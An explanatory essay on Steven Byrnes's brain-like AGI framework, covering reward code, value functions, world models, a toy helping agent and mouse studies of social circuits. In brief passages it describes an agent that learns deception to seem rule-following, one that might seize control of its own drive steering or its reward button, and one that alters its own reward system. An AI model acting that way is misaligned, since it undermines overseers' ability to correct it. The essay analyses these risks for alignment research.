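# What it would mean for a brain-like AGI to edit its social drives: reward code, value function and world model

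## The three parts of a brain-like agent

An agent could edit its social drives in three different ways. Suppose an artificial agent likes helping people. It might rewrite the rules that reward it when somebody feels better, so that they give less reward or reward something else. It might leave those rules alone and change how appealing it finds the idea of helping. Or it might keep both as they are and change its concept of a person, or of feeling better, so that the same rules and the same liking apply to different things. Everyday speech uses one phrase for all three because people can't directly change one part of their own minds at a time, though an artificial agent perhaps could.

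Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that could figure things out and get things done across the whole range that people and their societies manage. A *brain-like AGI* would do so using the learning principles of the human brain. Nobody has built one. The most detailed account of how one might work comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety in Boston. Byrnes expects such machines to be very dangerous unless somebody works out how to give them decent motives. Byrnes first set out the account in 2022 in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts, and has changed it a good deal since. A new version came out on 23 January 2026, and Byrnes rewrote several of the posts again in May and June. The revised series and a long set of working notes from July, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, give the current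 view.

### One thought, from proposal to learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that goes up when things go well. The *reward code* is the set of rules that computes the reward, and the *reward signal* is the number it outputs at a given moment. Byrnes's design adds two learned components. A *world model* holds the agent's concepts and its predictions about what leads to what, so the agent can try a plan in imagination before acting on it. A *value function*, or critic, estimates how good a thought or plan is before any reward arrives. Engineers call this arrangement actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, though Byrnes uses the term loosely enough to include a child who touches a hot stove, comes to think of it as bad and plans around it afterwards.

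Suppose the agent is at work when a stranger who is clearly lost stops nearby. Its world model produces a thought: *I could show this person the way*. Byrnes uses "thought" broadly, to cover plans, memories, perceptions and more or less anything else active in the world model at that moment. What the agent sees and understands limits what it can think. A person can't decide to see a cat that isn't there, for example. Thoughts mostly come one at a time because, in Byrnes's view, each one occupies most of the cortex. Someone choosing between the gym and the café therefore considers one and then the other.

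The value function scores the thought. In Byrnes's version, it is one of many learned predictors called *Thought Assessors*, of which there may be hundreds or thousands, according to an essay on the theory in Asterisk. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the innate circuitry, for instance that goosebumps or tears are coming. The value function predicts something more general, whether the thought is good or bad all things considered, which Byrnes calls its *valence*.

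Making a mistake in front of an admired colleague hurts, presumably in part because of some innate reaction. But no inborn circuit contains the concept "colleague", and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent it. The Thought Assessors, the bank of predictors, solve this problem by taking learned concepts as input and outputting a short list of quantities that the innate circuitry can already use.

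The innate circuitry then scores the thought. Usually it has no independent information about whether showing a stranger the way is a good idea, so it returns the value function's estimate unchanged. When it does have such information, from pain or taste for example, it substitutes its own number. Byrnes calls these "defer-to-predictor mode" and "override mode", and allows that real brains probably use some weighted mixture. A thought with a good score stays in place, where it can direct the muscles and call up further thoughts. If the score is bad, the thought disappears and the world model generates another.

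An agent does most things while deferring to its value function's estimates. Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. The climb takes thirty seconds and nothing rewarding happens on the way, but the value function's estimate keeps the person walking. The brainstem registers warmth only once the sweater is on, and then issues a reward that has some basis independent of that estimate.

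The value function then learns by moving its estimate some fraction of the way towards the reward that arrived. Byrnes calls this step *credit assignment*. In his first approximation, the credit goes to whatever concepts were active when the reward arrived. This rule can credit the wrong thing, as when somebody wins a prize and becomes attached to the underwear they had on. The agent doesn't choose where the credit goes, though people can influence it a little by controlling what they think about. Credit can also go to concepts that were active earlier. After a bout of nausea, people turn against whatever they tasted a few hours before, apparently because cells in the taste cortex stay marked for several hours after they fire.

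Because the credit goes to concepts, learning can be quick. A textbook algorithm in this family passes value backwards through time, one small step per attempt. At a third of a second per step, a person would need about ten million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes argues that a single lunch may be enough to make the bus ride to the restaurant attractive, because the concept "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus and at the first bite.

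The best-known evidence for a learning signal of this general kind comes from monkeys. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* excerpt describes how Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from dopamine neurons while the animals learned that a visual cue meant a treat. Once they had learned this, the extra dopamine came at the cue instead of the treat. If the treat then failed to appear, the neurons fired below their usual background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then postdocs at the Salk Institute, recognised the pattern as that of temporal-difference learning, the textbook method for training a critic. This is good evidence that brains compute something like "reward minus expectation", but because the reward was food, it doesn't show where social rewards come from.

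### What the genome fixes and what experience fills in

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs start out as noise and become useful only through experience. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, the third post of the series, puts more than 90% of the human brain in the *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*, where the genome specifies rules suited to a particular kind of animal. For example, one rule produces goosebumps in the cold, and another responds to under-nourishment by making the animal hungry and rewarding the cortex for finding food. Byrnes compares these rules to the dull but necessary code in a company's software that attaches the right form to a tax return depending on the state.

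The reward code sits in the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits also run reflexes and release hormones. The world model and the value function are learned. The world model is mainly in the cortex, and the value function is in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives much of the dopamine signal. The genome also supplies the learning algorithms and rough wiring for these two parts, but their content comes from experience.

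Byrnes argues for drawing the line here using the example of a mouse. A dark shape that expands overhead often means a bird of prey, and a mouse has to run from it the first time. So the genome needs to connect a detector for expanding dark shapes to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex can't be the detector, because it learns its own patterns and the genome can't specify in advance which cells, if any, will represent this one. Mammals have a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, and on Byrnes's account it exists to give the hard-wired rules a reliable input. This explains why mammals have two visual systems, which otherwise looks redundant, and it's probably the most persuasive part of the case. However, the argument assumes that the brain is well designed, and evolution doesn't always produce good designs.

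Some measurements fit this division. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 51% in chickens and 87% in humans, roughly as one would expect if flexible behaviour depended on a large learning system. Asterisk also cites 2023 work in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem hold a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. A region full of specialised rules ought to need more cell types than a general-purpose learner. Both findings are suggestive at most, and a region might have many cell types for plenty of other reasons.

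The division also separates innate drives from desires. An *innate drive* is one rule in the reward code, such as "pain is bad". A *desire* is a concept in the world model that the value function has come to score positively. "I want to get out of debt" is a desire, and it can't be an innate drive because the hypothalamus has no concept of debt. *Two subsystems* uses "altruism-related innate drives" to mean whatever circuitry leads people to find altruistic acts motivating. The dictionary concept of altruism is in a different part of the brain and may have a complicated relation to that circuitry. In ordinary use, "social drive" may refer to the circuitry, the desire, or the concepts on which both depend.

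The two subsystems are parts of one agent, not base urges and a better self competing for control. Neither is an agent by itself. The reward code has no plans and no understanding of the world, while the learned side can't hold on to a thought that gets a bad verdict. Byrnes gives the example of an animal or machine that thinks *I am going to alter my own Steering Subsystem*. The thought gets its scores like any other, and the Steering Subsystem's fixed rules return a good verdict. The whole agent has then made the decision, using all of its parts, and neither subsystem has outwitted the other.

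In a machine, programmers would take over the genome's role. The *Notes on technical alignment* describe a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they like, whether or not it resembles an animal's. Byrnes considers this choice "by far our most important intervention point". A company could write a drive to raise a particular bank balance. Byrnes thinks this is the obvious thing to do, but that it would be disastrous once the agent became clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. The world model and the value function would develop during training and keep changing for as long as the agent kept learning.

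### How far to trust the picture

The three-part division makes one claim about brains and another about machines, and one could be true and the other false. The claim about brains is a hypothesis, which Byrnes presents as his own belief rather than the consensus of neuroscientists. Evolutionary psychologists in the tradition of Steven Pinker would reject the idea that the cortex starts out blank, and there are also doubts about whether the parts are as separate as the division requires. An essayist in Asterisk finds the theory exciting but calls it far from validated in its details, and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

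The bank of predictors has perhaps the most concrete support, which comes from fruit flies. A fly has around twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each signaling to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the part of its brain that learns associations. So at least one brain seems to train many separate predictors with separate teaching signals. That makes the Thought Assessors more biologically plausible, but it doesn't show whether any of them does what Byrnes needs to explain human social drives.

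For machines, the division is a design proposal, which engineers could follow even if the neuroscience turned out to be wrong. They may not, though. Today's large language models got most of their abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote, which is very different from growing a value function under hand-written drives. If scaled-up models of that kind turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture has little relevance to AI safety, as the essay in Asterisk acknowledges. Byrnes doubts that they will be enough. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

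### A small agent with numbers

A toy version of the agent, small enough to work through by hand, makes the three parts easier to distinguish. It chooses between two thoughts, helping the stranger and carrying on with work.

The world model supplies the content of each thought. Helping contains the concept "a person is relieved" in amount 1, where the amount measures how strongly the concept figures in the thought. Carrying on with work doesn't contain it at all. The value function holds a learned value for the concept, which starts at 1.0. A thought's score is the amount of the concept multiplied by its value:

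score of helping = 1 × 1.0 = 1.0

score of working = 0.6

The score for work comes from other concepts, such as progress on the task, and the example holds it at 0.6. The agent acts on the thought with the higher score.

The reward code contains one relevant rule, which pays 1 when a person is relieved and 0 when nobody is. After the agent has helped and the reward signal has come in, the value of the concept changes as follows:

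new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The 0.1 is the learning rate, so each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the value function's estimate and the reward code's output. Only the values of active concepts change, which is the simplest form of credit assignment.

So the agent compares 1.0 with 0.6, stops work and shows the stranger the way. The stranger is relieved, and the reward code gives a reward of 1. The new value is 1.0 + 0.1 × (1 − 1.0) = 1.0. The estimate was right, so it doesn't change, and the agent will help the next lost person for the same reason.

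If the agent gives bad directions, the relief it imagined when it thought of helping doesn't follow. The reward is 0, so the value of helping drops to 1.0 + 0.1 × (0 − 1.0) = 0.9. This corresponds to the monkeys' neurons falling quiet when the treat failed to come. Helping still has a higher value than work (0.9 against 0.6), and one success afterwards raises the value of helping to 0.91.

The starting value of 1.0 is the value the rule converges to. If the concept started at 0, its value would be 0.1 after one rewarded experience, 0.19 after two, and 1 − 0.9ⁿ after *n*, which passes 0.6 at the ninth and reaches 0.99 at the forty-fourth. But work scores higher until the ninth experience, so an agent left to its own preferences would never help and would never find out that relief is rewarding. Something else has to expose it to relief, perhaps the sight of other people being helped, or a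 reward for trying new things. *Two subsystems* makes a similar point about curiosity, which Byrnes thinks an AGI will need as an innate drive early in training and could probably do without later.

The toy is much simpler than Byrnes's model. It has a single score where he has a whole bank of them, and its reward code, in his terms, defers throughout the choice and overrides only with the outcome. The largest simplification is the phrase "pays 1 when a person is relieved". An inborn circuit has no concept of relief or debt, and getting hand-written rules to respond to another person's feelings is the hard part of building what Byrnes calls *sympathy reward*, the innate reward from thinking that someone you like feels good.

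| Part | Source of its content | Where Byrnes places it in the brain | In the small agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The genome, or a programmer | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Pays 1 for relief |
| Value function | Learning from reward | Mainly the striatum | Gives the concept of relief a value of 1.0 |
| World model | Learning to predict the world | Mainly the cortex | Puts relief in the thought of helping, in amount 1 |

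Each of the three ways to edit a social drive changes a different number. Rewriting the reward code changes the reward for relief, editing the value function changes the value assigned to the concept of relief, and editing the world model changes how much relief the thought of helping contains. All three numbers start at 1. Someone who could only watch the agent help strangers couldn't tell how large each number was, or that there were three.

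## The view that social drives are the reward code

On the simplest reading, a social drive is a rule in the reward code. Sympathy, for example, is something like the rule that gives the small agent a reward of 1 when a person is relieved. The agent's fondness for particular people and its plans to help them grow out of what the rule has rewarded, and anyone who wants to edit the drive has to rewrite the rule. Byrnes provides most of the material for this view, and his advice that programmers should first intervene in the reward function fits it well. But he doesn't hold the view in this simple form, since he also thinks that agents judge their plans by learned values. So the view needs some argument for treating the rule as the drive and the values as its products.

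Probably the best argument for this view comes from Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (November 2025), which holds that a desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward, and that otherwise the agent soon unlearns it. An agent might come to like helping through some accident of learning, but if no rule rewards helping, the liking wears off. Beren Millidge had argued in 2023 that evolution didn't need to build empathy specially, because it follows naturally from a learned model of reward. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that one's own feelings and other people's aren't very similar cases, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. The reply is convincing for an agent that never stops learning from reward. But if somebody froze the agent's values, its liking for helping would survive without any rule that rewards it.

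Byrnes also thinks that much of the variation in personality comes from differences in how heavily people's reward codes weight one thing against another, although he expects the relationship between these weights and visible traits such as extraversion to be complicated. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that an AGI based on reinforcement learning would have no innate concern for other people's approval unless programmers wrote one into the source code, and that nobody yet knows how to write it.

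### How a rule could respond to somebody's feelings

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes how an inborn circuit could reward relief without having a concept of it. The proposal has several stages, only some of which are hand-written.

Byrnes's account starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. One responds to simple patterns of shape and motion like those of a skittering spider, so a centipede can set it off and a motionless spider may not. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have similar detectors for their own species, since nearly all behave differently towards their own kind, for instance when they mate, fight or huddle. In humans these detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. When one of these detectors fires, it switches on an internal flag that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same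 species).

People care about absent friends, but the innate detectors can switch on the flag only while the other person is present. Byrnes therefore adds a learned detector, one of the Thought Assessors, that predicts whether the flag is on. Suppose the agent knows somebody called Zoe. Her face and voice have switched on the flag many times, so the concept of Zoe comes to predict it. That prediction can then switch on the flag without the innate detectors, for example when the agent reads a letter from Zoe.

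If this learned detector learned all the time, it would eventually respond only to people in plain view. Whenever the agent thought about Zoe in her absence, the innate detectors would not respond, so the learning rule would treat the learned detector's response as a false alarm. Byrnes makes a similar point about spiders: a person whose fear depended entirely on seeing one could feel better by closing their eyes. He proposes varying the learning rate from moment to moment, so that the detector learns while the agent is attending to what it sees and hears. During memory and imagination, the detector stops learning but still gives an output.

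Attention also affects what a person learns to be nervous about. When a spider appears, an involuntary reflex turns the person's eyes and thoughts towards it. Without the reflex, somebody daydreaming about a pop star when the spider appeared would learn to be nervous about the pop star.

The agent now has a flag that signals when it is thinking about a person, but it still needs a signal for how that person feels. Byrnes proposes reusing the machinery the agent has for its own feelings. The world model contains concepts of bodily states such as stress, and a second predictor learns to translate these concepts into signals the innate circuitry can use. The predictor learns only while the agent is attending to its own body, so it learns almost trivial associations, such as that the conscious feeling of stress goes with actual stress. When the flag comes on, the agent stops attending to its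 own body for a fraction of a second. Its concepts of feelings no longer have to match its own state, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active and the predictor signals stress. Because the flag is on, the innate circuitry treats the signal as information about her.

Byrnes imagines Zoe as a tyrannical boss to show why this predictor has to be separate from the others. A predictor that works from the sight of Zoe will learn that meeting her is stressful for the agent, while the one that works from concepts of feeling responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed. Keeping them separate lets the innate circuitry receive both pieces of information at once.

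The mechanism works only for feelings. If the agent imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the innate circuitry can't use that information, because it has signals for pain, temperature and arousal but not for saxophones. A rule built this way can reward the agent when Zoe seems pleased, but it can't directly reward the agent when Zoe gets what she was trying to get.

Two more quantities turn her apparent feelings into a reward. One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. If it is positive, Zoe's pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant, and if it is negative, both effects reverse. The other is the jolt of arousal the agent gets on noticing her, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes reacts more strongly to a boss's feelings than to a neighbour's, even if both are friends. Leaving out most of the detail, the rule is

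reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × how good the other person seems to feel

In the small agent all three are 1 when the stranger is relieved, and the reward is 1.

Byrnes is much surer of the early stages than of the later ones. He calls the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the parts involving attention, and describes the final circuit as speculative and at best oversimplified. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would hold the friend-or-enemy setting. The sequence is best understood as showing that hand-written rules could respond to feelings without containing a concept of them. This view of social drives depends most on that possibility, but whether human brains work this way is an open question.

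### Approval from the same circuit

Approval reward is the reward the agent gets when someone who seems pleased, such as Zoe, is thinking about the agent. Byrnes thinks the circuit can produce this reward without working out what Zoe's pleasure is about. The circuit fires most strongly when something about another person grabs the agent's attention, and the strongest triggers are eye contact, a face turning towards the agent, and somebody saying "hey". At such moments the other person is nearly always thinking about the agent. The rule rewards Zoe's pleasure in general, but so much of the reward arrives while Zoe is looking at the agent that the agent ends up wanting Zoe to like it.

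*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the agent. For friends, the rewards are sympathy reward and approval reward. For enemies, they are "Schadenfreude Reward", which makes their suffering attractive, and "Provocation Reward", which makes picking fights with them attractive. The four names refer to clusters in the circuit's output, and there needn't be a separate piece of code for each.

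If one circuit produces both sympathy and approval, deleting it removes both, so an editor who wants to keep only one has to change what triggers the circuit. Byrnes uses differences in triggers to explain why some people seem to have much more of one than the other. Suppose Phoebe reacts to eye contact but hardly at all to a voice in the distance. Most of her reward will come while people are attending to her, so she'll grow up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes hasn't checked this prediction against data. He also says there was no reason to expect a single circuit in advance, and that there could have been "two or three or seven". In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would choose the number.

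Byrnes now thinks that people care more about someone's approval when dealing with that person feels high-stakes. He used to think that people want to be liked by those they like. His nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration but didn't care at all that a four-year-old idolised him.

### What an editor could change

Changing the strength of the rule is the smallest edit. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that an agent with overwhelmingly strong sympathy reward would want to maximise pleasure at any cost, and might strap everybody to tables on heroin drips. If the reward is vanishingly weak, it has no effect on what the agent does. Byrnes thinks some range in between should work, but he can't say where it is. He also thinks approval reward holds sympathy back in people. Sympathy alone gives some reason to put an unhappy person into a machine that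 simulates a happy life, but most people refuse because they care about other people's wishes and about what sort of person would do that. So the safe strength for one rule may depend on the strength of the other.

An editor could also reverse the sign of the setting. Byrnes wants to leave schadenfreude and provocation out of an AGI, so that the rule covers only the friendly half of the range. This seems wise, because if the setting could go below zero, changing that one number could turn an agent that wants to relieve people's suffering into one that enjoys it.

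Changing the trigger gives an editor the most choices. Human sympathy can extend to teddy bears and has sometimes failed to extend to slaves. A programmer could widen or narrow the range of an agent's sympathy by choosing the detectors that trigger it. Byrnes leans towards tuning them to people and not to animals, reasoning that most people want animals treated well and the agent would take that into account. He also suggests using video classifiers to pick the people whose approval the agent wants.

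A reward trigger can also go wrong less obviously, by teaching the agent a different desire from the one intended. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot visibly follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following rules, which it could satisfy through deception. Human approval reward can also occur when nobody is watching, because it responds to the agent's own thought of how it would look to people it admires. The two reward rules might reinforce the same behaviour on most days, but replacing one with the other would still change what the agent wanted.

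An agent can sometimes get around a rule without editing it. *Social drives 1* lists five ways for sympathy to fail: ignoring the other person, not seeing them as a person, seeing them as an enemy, seeing them as unimportant, and believing that they're fine when they aren't. A sympathetic agent finds another person's suffering unpleasant, so the rule gives it a reason to look away. Byrnes thinks approval reward helps prevent this in people, as does anxiety, which makes suffering hard to ignore.

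Finally, somebody could add or delete the whole rule. Deleting it is easy if the programmers know which code produces it. Adding it is much harder, because the code has to find the agent's concepts of human emotion. The *Notes* describe three methods. Programmers could give the agent humanlike feelings of its own and copy the biological mechanism. They could write the concepts by hand, but Byrnes suspects this is incoherent, because what matters is how a concept connects to everything else the agent knows. Or they could let the agent learn about people by watching a lot of video, then search its world model for the relevant concepts and label them. Byrnes tentatively prefers this last method. With it, even a newly written reward rule would rely on a learned component, so the reward code would be less separate from what the agent learns than the view suggests.

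### Whether the edit works at once

If an editor sets the weight on sympathy to 0, the agent's next actions depend on how its reward code and learned values connect.

In one arrangement, each drive has its own learned predictor, and the reward code combines their outputs when it scores a thought. The small agent would then have a predictor for sympathy, which gives helping a value of 1.0, and the score would be

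score of helping = sympathy weight × 1.0

With the weight at 1, helping the stranger scores 1.0, which beats the 0.6 for work. If the editor sets the weight to 0, the score for helping drops to 0 at once, and the agent keeps working and ignores the stranger without having to learn anything. Any weight below 0.6 has the same effect on this choice. The predictor's output is still 1.0, so if the editor turns the weight back up to 1, the agent is immediately as helpful as before. This requires the sympathy predictor to learn from the signal before the reward code applies the weight. Otherwise the predictor's output would also drift towards 0, and turning the weight back up would do little at first.

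Byrnes calls this "real-time steering". In his example, a person who feels very sick finds eating cake unpleasant, and also loses interest in plans to eat it and even, a little, in the idea of it. He expects people will need to be able to redirect an AGI's deepest desires as quickly as a driver can turn a car, though he isn't sure how to use this ability and says the agent might try to take control of the steering. Separate predictors also let an engineer see how much each drive, such as sympathy, contributes to a plan's appeal without having to understand the plan.

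The other arrangement has a single learned value, which the agent trains on the total reward after the code has applied all the weights. The small agent in its original form works this way. Its value of 1.0 for relief already includes the sympathy weight, which doesn't appear anywhere else in the score:

score of helping = 1 × 1.0 = 1.0

Setting the weight to 0 changes the reward the code will give next time, but not this score. The agent stops to help the stranger as before, and its behaviour changes only as the learned value adjusts to the new reward. So an agent with one learned value stays sympathetic for a while after sympathy is gone from its reward code. This is awkward for the view that the drive is just the rule in the reward code.

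It isn't clear which arrangement brains use. The cake example fits separate predictors, but a single learned value could produce the same result if it took nausea as an input and had learned from earlier illnesses that eating while sick ends badly. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need a bodily state the subject had never been in. In Byrnes's model, the brain has specialised predictors alongside a general value function, so an edit to a human drive might take effect partly at once and partly with a delay. For machines he recommends separate predictors, and notes that any system with a learned value function could have them.

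### Switching social circuits in mice

Neuroscientists can already alter innate social circuits in animals, most precisely in mice. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females usually care for them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) searched a region at the front of the hypothalamus for the cells behind this difference. They found that many of the neurons active during parental care produce a small signalling molecule called galanin, then tested the effects of destroying and activating these neurons.

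The team injected a virus that made the galanin cells produce a toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average. Virgin females that lost more than half of these cells stopped caring for pups, and more of them attacked pups. Among males that had mated and lived with a pregnant female, 2 of the 14 that lost more than half of the cells behaved like fathers, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Killing a similar share of a different cell type in the same region didn't change parenting, so damage from the injection can't explain the result.

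Wu and colleagues gave the galanin cells of virgin males a light-sensitive protein, then turned the cells on by shining blue light into the region whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 without it. The light also led them to groom the pups, though the researchers had selected them because they attacked.

The speed of this change suggests that an innate circuit can redirect social behaviour without new learning. But the light may have triggered grooming and blocked attacks fairly directly, without changing how attractive the males found the pups. The virgin males groomed pups but didn't retrieve them or build nests, and fathers that received the light groomed more and crouched over their pups less. The light also made the virgin males less aggressive towards other males. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional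 circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, later traced how the same neurons coordinate the movements, motivation and hormones involved in parenting, so the cells are probably more like a control centre for several functions than a single reward rule.

Mice also change their response to pups without experimental intervention. In the 2014 study, males tested one or two days after mating attacked pups, as did those tested at 10 to 12 days. None tested at 17 to 20 days attacked, and half of them were already behaving like fathers, although they hadn't met their own litter. So the change can't have come from finding their own pups rewarding. Virgin males with a mutation that impairs pheromone detection also attacked much less, and many looked after the pups. In their case, changing the input to the innate circuits had roughly the same effect as changing the circuits.

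Work on loneliness gives better evidence about motivation. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sister mice for up to five days and found that the longer they had been apart, the more time they spent together when reunited. They also found one group of hypothalamic neurons that was active during isolation and became inactive on reunion, and another that did the reverse. Many neurons in the second group connect directly to the first and probably inhibit it.

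When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that had company all along, the animals behaved as if they'd been alone. They spent more time with other mice and more often chose a chamber with another mouse in it. When the light came before the meeting, longer stimulation had a larger effect. The mice also avoided places where the light came on, so the activity was apparently unpleasant. Switching the neurons off after isolation made the mice less eager for company. The test groups had 7 to 11 animals.

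These results resemble real-time steering more closely than the grooming does. The mice already knew how to approach other mice, and turning up one innate signal immediately made them do so more. But nobody measured the mice's learned values, so the signal may have affected approach behaviour directly. The evidence for the opposite signal is also weaker. Light on the reunion neurons reduced isolated mice's appetite for company, and the mice preferred places where the light came on, but silencing the same neurons didn't make them more sociable. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method may have missed some of the cells, or that something else also reduces a mouse's appetite for company once it has had enough.

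Byrnes cites this study as evidence about loneliness, which he assigns to a different circuit from sympathy. Nobody has yet switched on or off a sympathy circuit of the kind he describes. The closest behaviour he mentions is in rats, which will free a trapped companion if they're friendly with it, but he grants that a rule rewarding the sound of a happy squeak might be enough to explain that.

Soft touch can satisfy the loneliness circuit in mice, even when it doesn't come from another mouse. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider became as eager for company as mice in complete isolation. But when Liu and colleagues had isolated mice run 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, the mice wanted less contact with other mice afterwards. A bare tunnel had no such effect. The touch of the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons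 recorded.

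## The view that social drives are the learned values

If an agent kept helping strangers after its rule for sympathy was deleted, it would still seem to care about them. The small agent with a single learned value behaves this way for a while. Some researchers conclude that what an agent cares about is in its value function. On this view, the reward code explains how the agent came to care about those things, as childhood might explain an adult's values, but changing what the agent cares about requires changing the learned scores.

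### What reward does to an agent

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the best-known argument for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner thinks reward shapes what a reinforcement learning agent wants but is not itself the thing wanted, although textbooks often describe the agent as trying to get as much reward as possible. If you eat pizza with friends and the taste triggers a reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as that it would be fun to see your friends or that the pizza shop is nearby. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward, so you end up wanting pizza and company. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has fewer pleasant associations.

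Turner also imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Eventually the robot works out what the button does. It could seize the button and press it all day, but training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, and none of those thoughts leads it to press the button.

There are two standard reasons to expect the robot to go for the button anyway. The first is that some learning algorithms provably converge on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent tries everything, which would soon kill a real agent. By the same reasoning, a person would inevitably cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The second reason is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. And if the goal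 in a training maze is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that like red things.

Turner was writing about algorithms that learn which actions to take without planning ahead, though Turner expected the argument to carry over to agents that plan. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner concedes that people seem to care a little about pleasure for its own sake, and that most would probably rather have the enjoyment of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the enjoyment. Turner also now thinks reward-seeking is more likely in language models than it seemed in 2022, because they are trained on text about reward before they are trained with rewards.

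The disagreement depends largely on how engineers build the agent. An agent could predict how much reward its code would give for each plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction. It would literally want reward, and rewriting its reward code would redirect it as soon as it learned of the change. The small agent looks up the value of relief and acts on that, without predicting reward.

### Shards and critics

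With Quintin Pope, Turner developed the argument into a theory of human values called shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. These become a friendship shard. The reaction to a smile may be innate, but the shard is learned, so on this theory someone who lost the reaction tomorrow would still have the friendship shard, at least at first.

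Seth Herd, who has worked on computer models of the brain's decision-making, proposes in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that human values are nearly the same as values in reinforcement learning, which are a critic's estimates of future reward. On his account, when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom is triggering dopamine.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When a cue predicts food only half the time, animals release roughly half as much dopamine when they see it. Monkeys release dopamine when they're about to find out how much water they will get, even if finding out doesn't change the amount. Brain scans of people show activity consistent with dopamine release when they receive money or social rewards. None of these experiments tests a concept as abstract as freedom, and Herd presents the step to such concepts as an extrapolation. Herd also looked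 for hard evidence that social approval is an innate reward rather than a learned one, and found none. This leaves more room for the view that social drives are learned, though it doesn't show that approval is learned.

One commenter on Herd's essay objected that heroin would excite anybody's reward system, yet most people don't prefer it. The commenter argued that if you could isolate a person's reward circuitry, you wouldn't find their dislike of heroin in it. This seems right, but it is mainly a problem for the view that drives are the reward code. Herd replied that people who avoid heroin are imagining withdrawal and squalor, and that the critic gives those outcomes a very bad score. The commenter also thought that much of what a person values is stored in the *actor*, the part that selects thoughts and actions. Herd agreed that people sometimes act from habit without consulting the critic.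 So an edit to the value function could leave some social behaviour untouched, such as automatically thanking a bus driver.

### Judging plans by current settings

Byrnes makes a similar point with cocaine, which he has never tried. He knows it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels more or less nothing when he imagines taking it, because the parts of his brain that score thoughts have no experience of it to learn from. Reading neuroscience papers about cocaine doesn't change this. People get addicted by using the drug, because credit assignment responds strongly to intense feelings and hardly at all to hearsay.

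An agent's world model can contain the correct belief that a plan will lead to a large reward while its value function gives the plan a low score. Byrnes thinks the agent will mostly act on the score. Knowing about the discrepancy doesn't remove it. The agent judges a plan by how good its likely consequences look under its current values, even if different values would predict its future rewards better.

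Information does sometimes seem to change what people want. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. De Font Reaulx concludes that inference can revise values directly. Another explanation is that reading the label adds the concept of a fattening food, which may already have a bad score, to the thought of eating the donut. The thought then becomes less attractive without any change in learned values. The cocaine reader's case differs because "very intense feelings" may have no strong score of its own for someone who hasn't had them. The donut example doesn't show which explanation is right, since both predict that the person will put the donut down.

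### Finding the concept and changing its score

If an agent's desires are learned scores, an editor needs to find the right concept in the world model and change the score that the value function gives it. Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023) describes a version of this, starting with a human example. If, at an impressionable age, you hear the person you admire most say that the moon is wonderful, you might become a moon enthusiast. On Byrnes's account, your concept of the moon has acquired a high score. He treats the score of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the scores of its parts, so moon trading cards and the idea of going to the moon also become attractive, while a plot to blow up the moon becomes upsetting. All of this can happen without any change to your innate drives.

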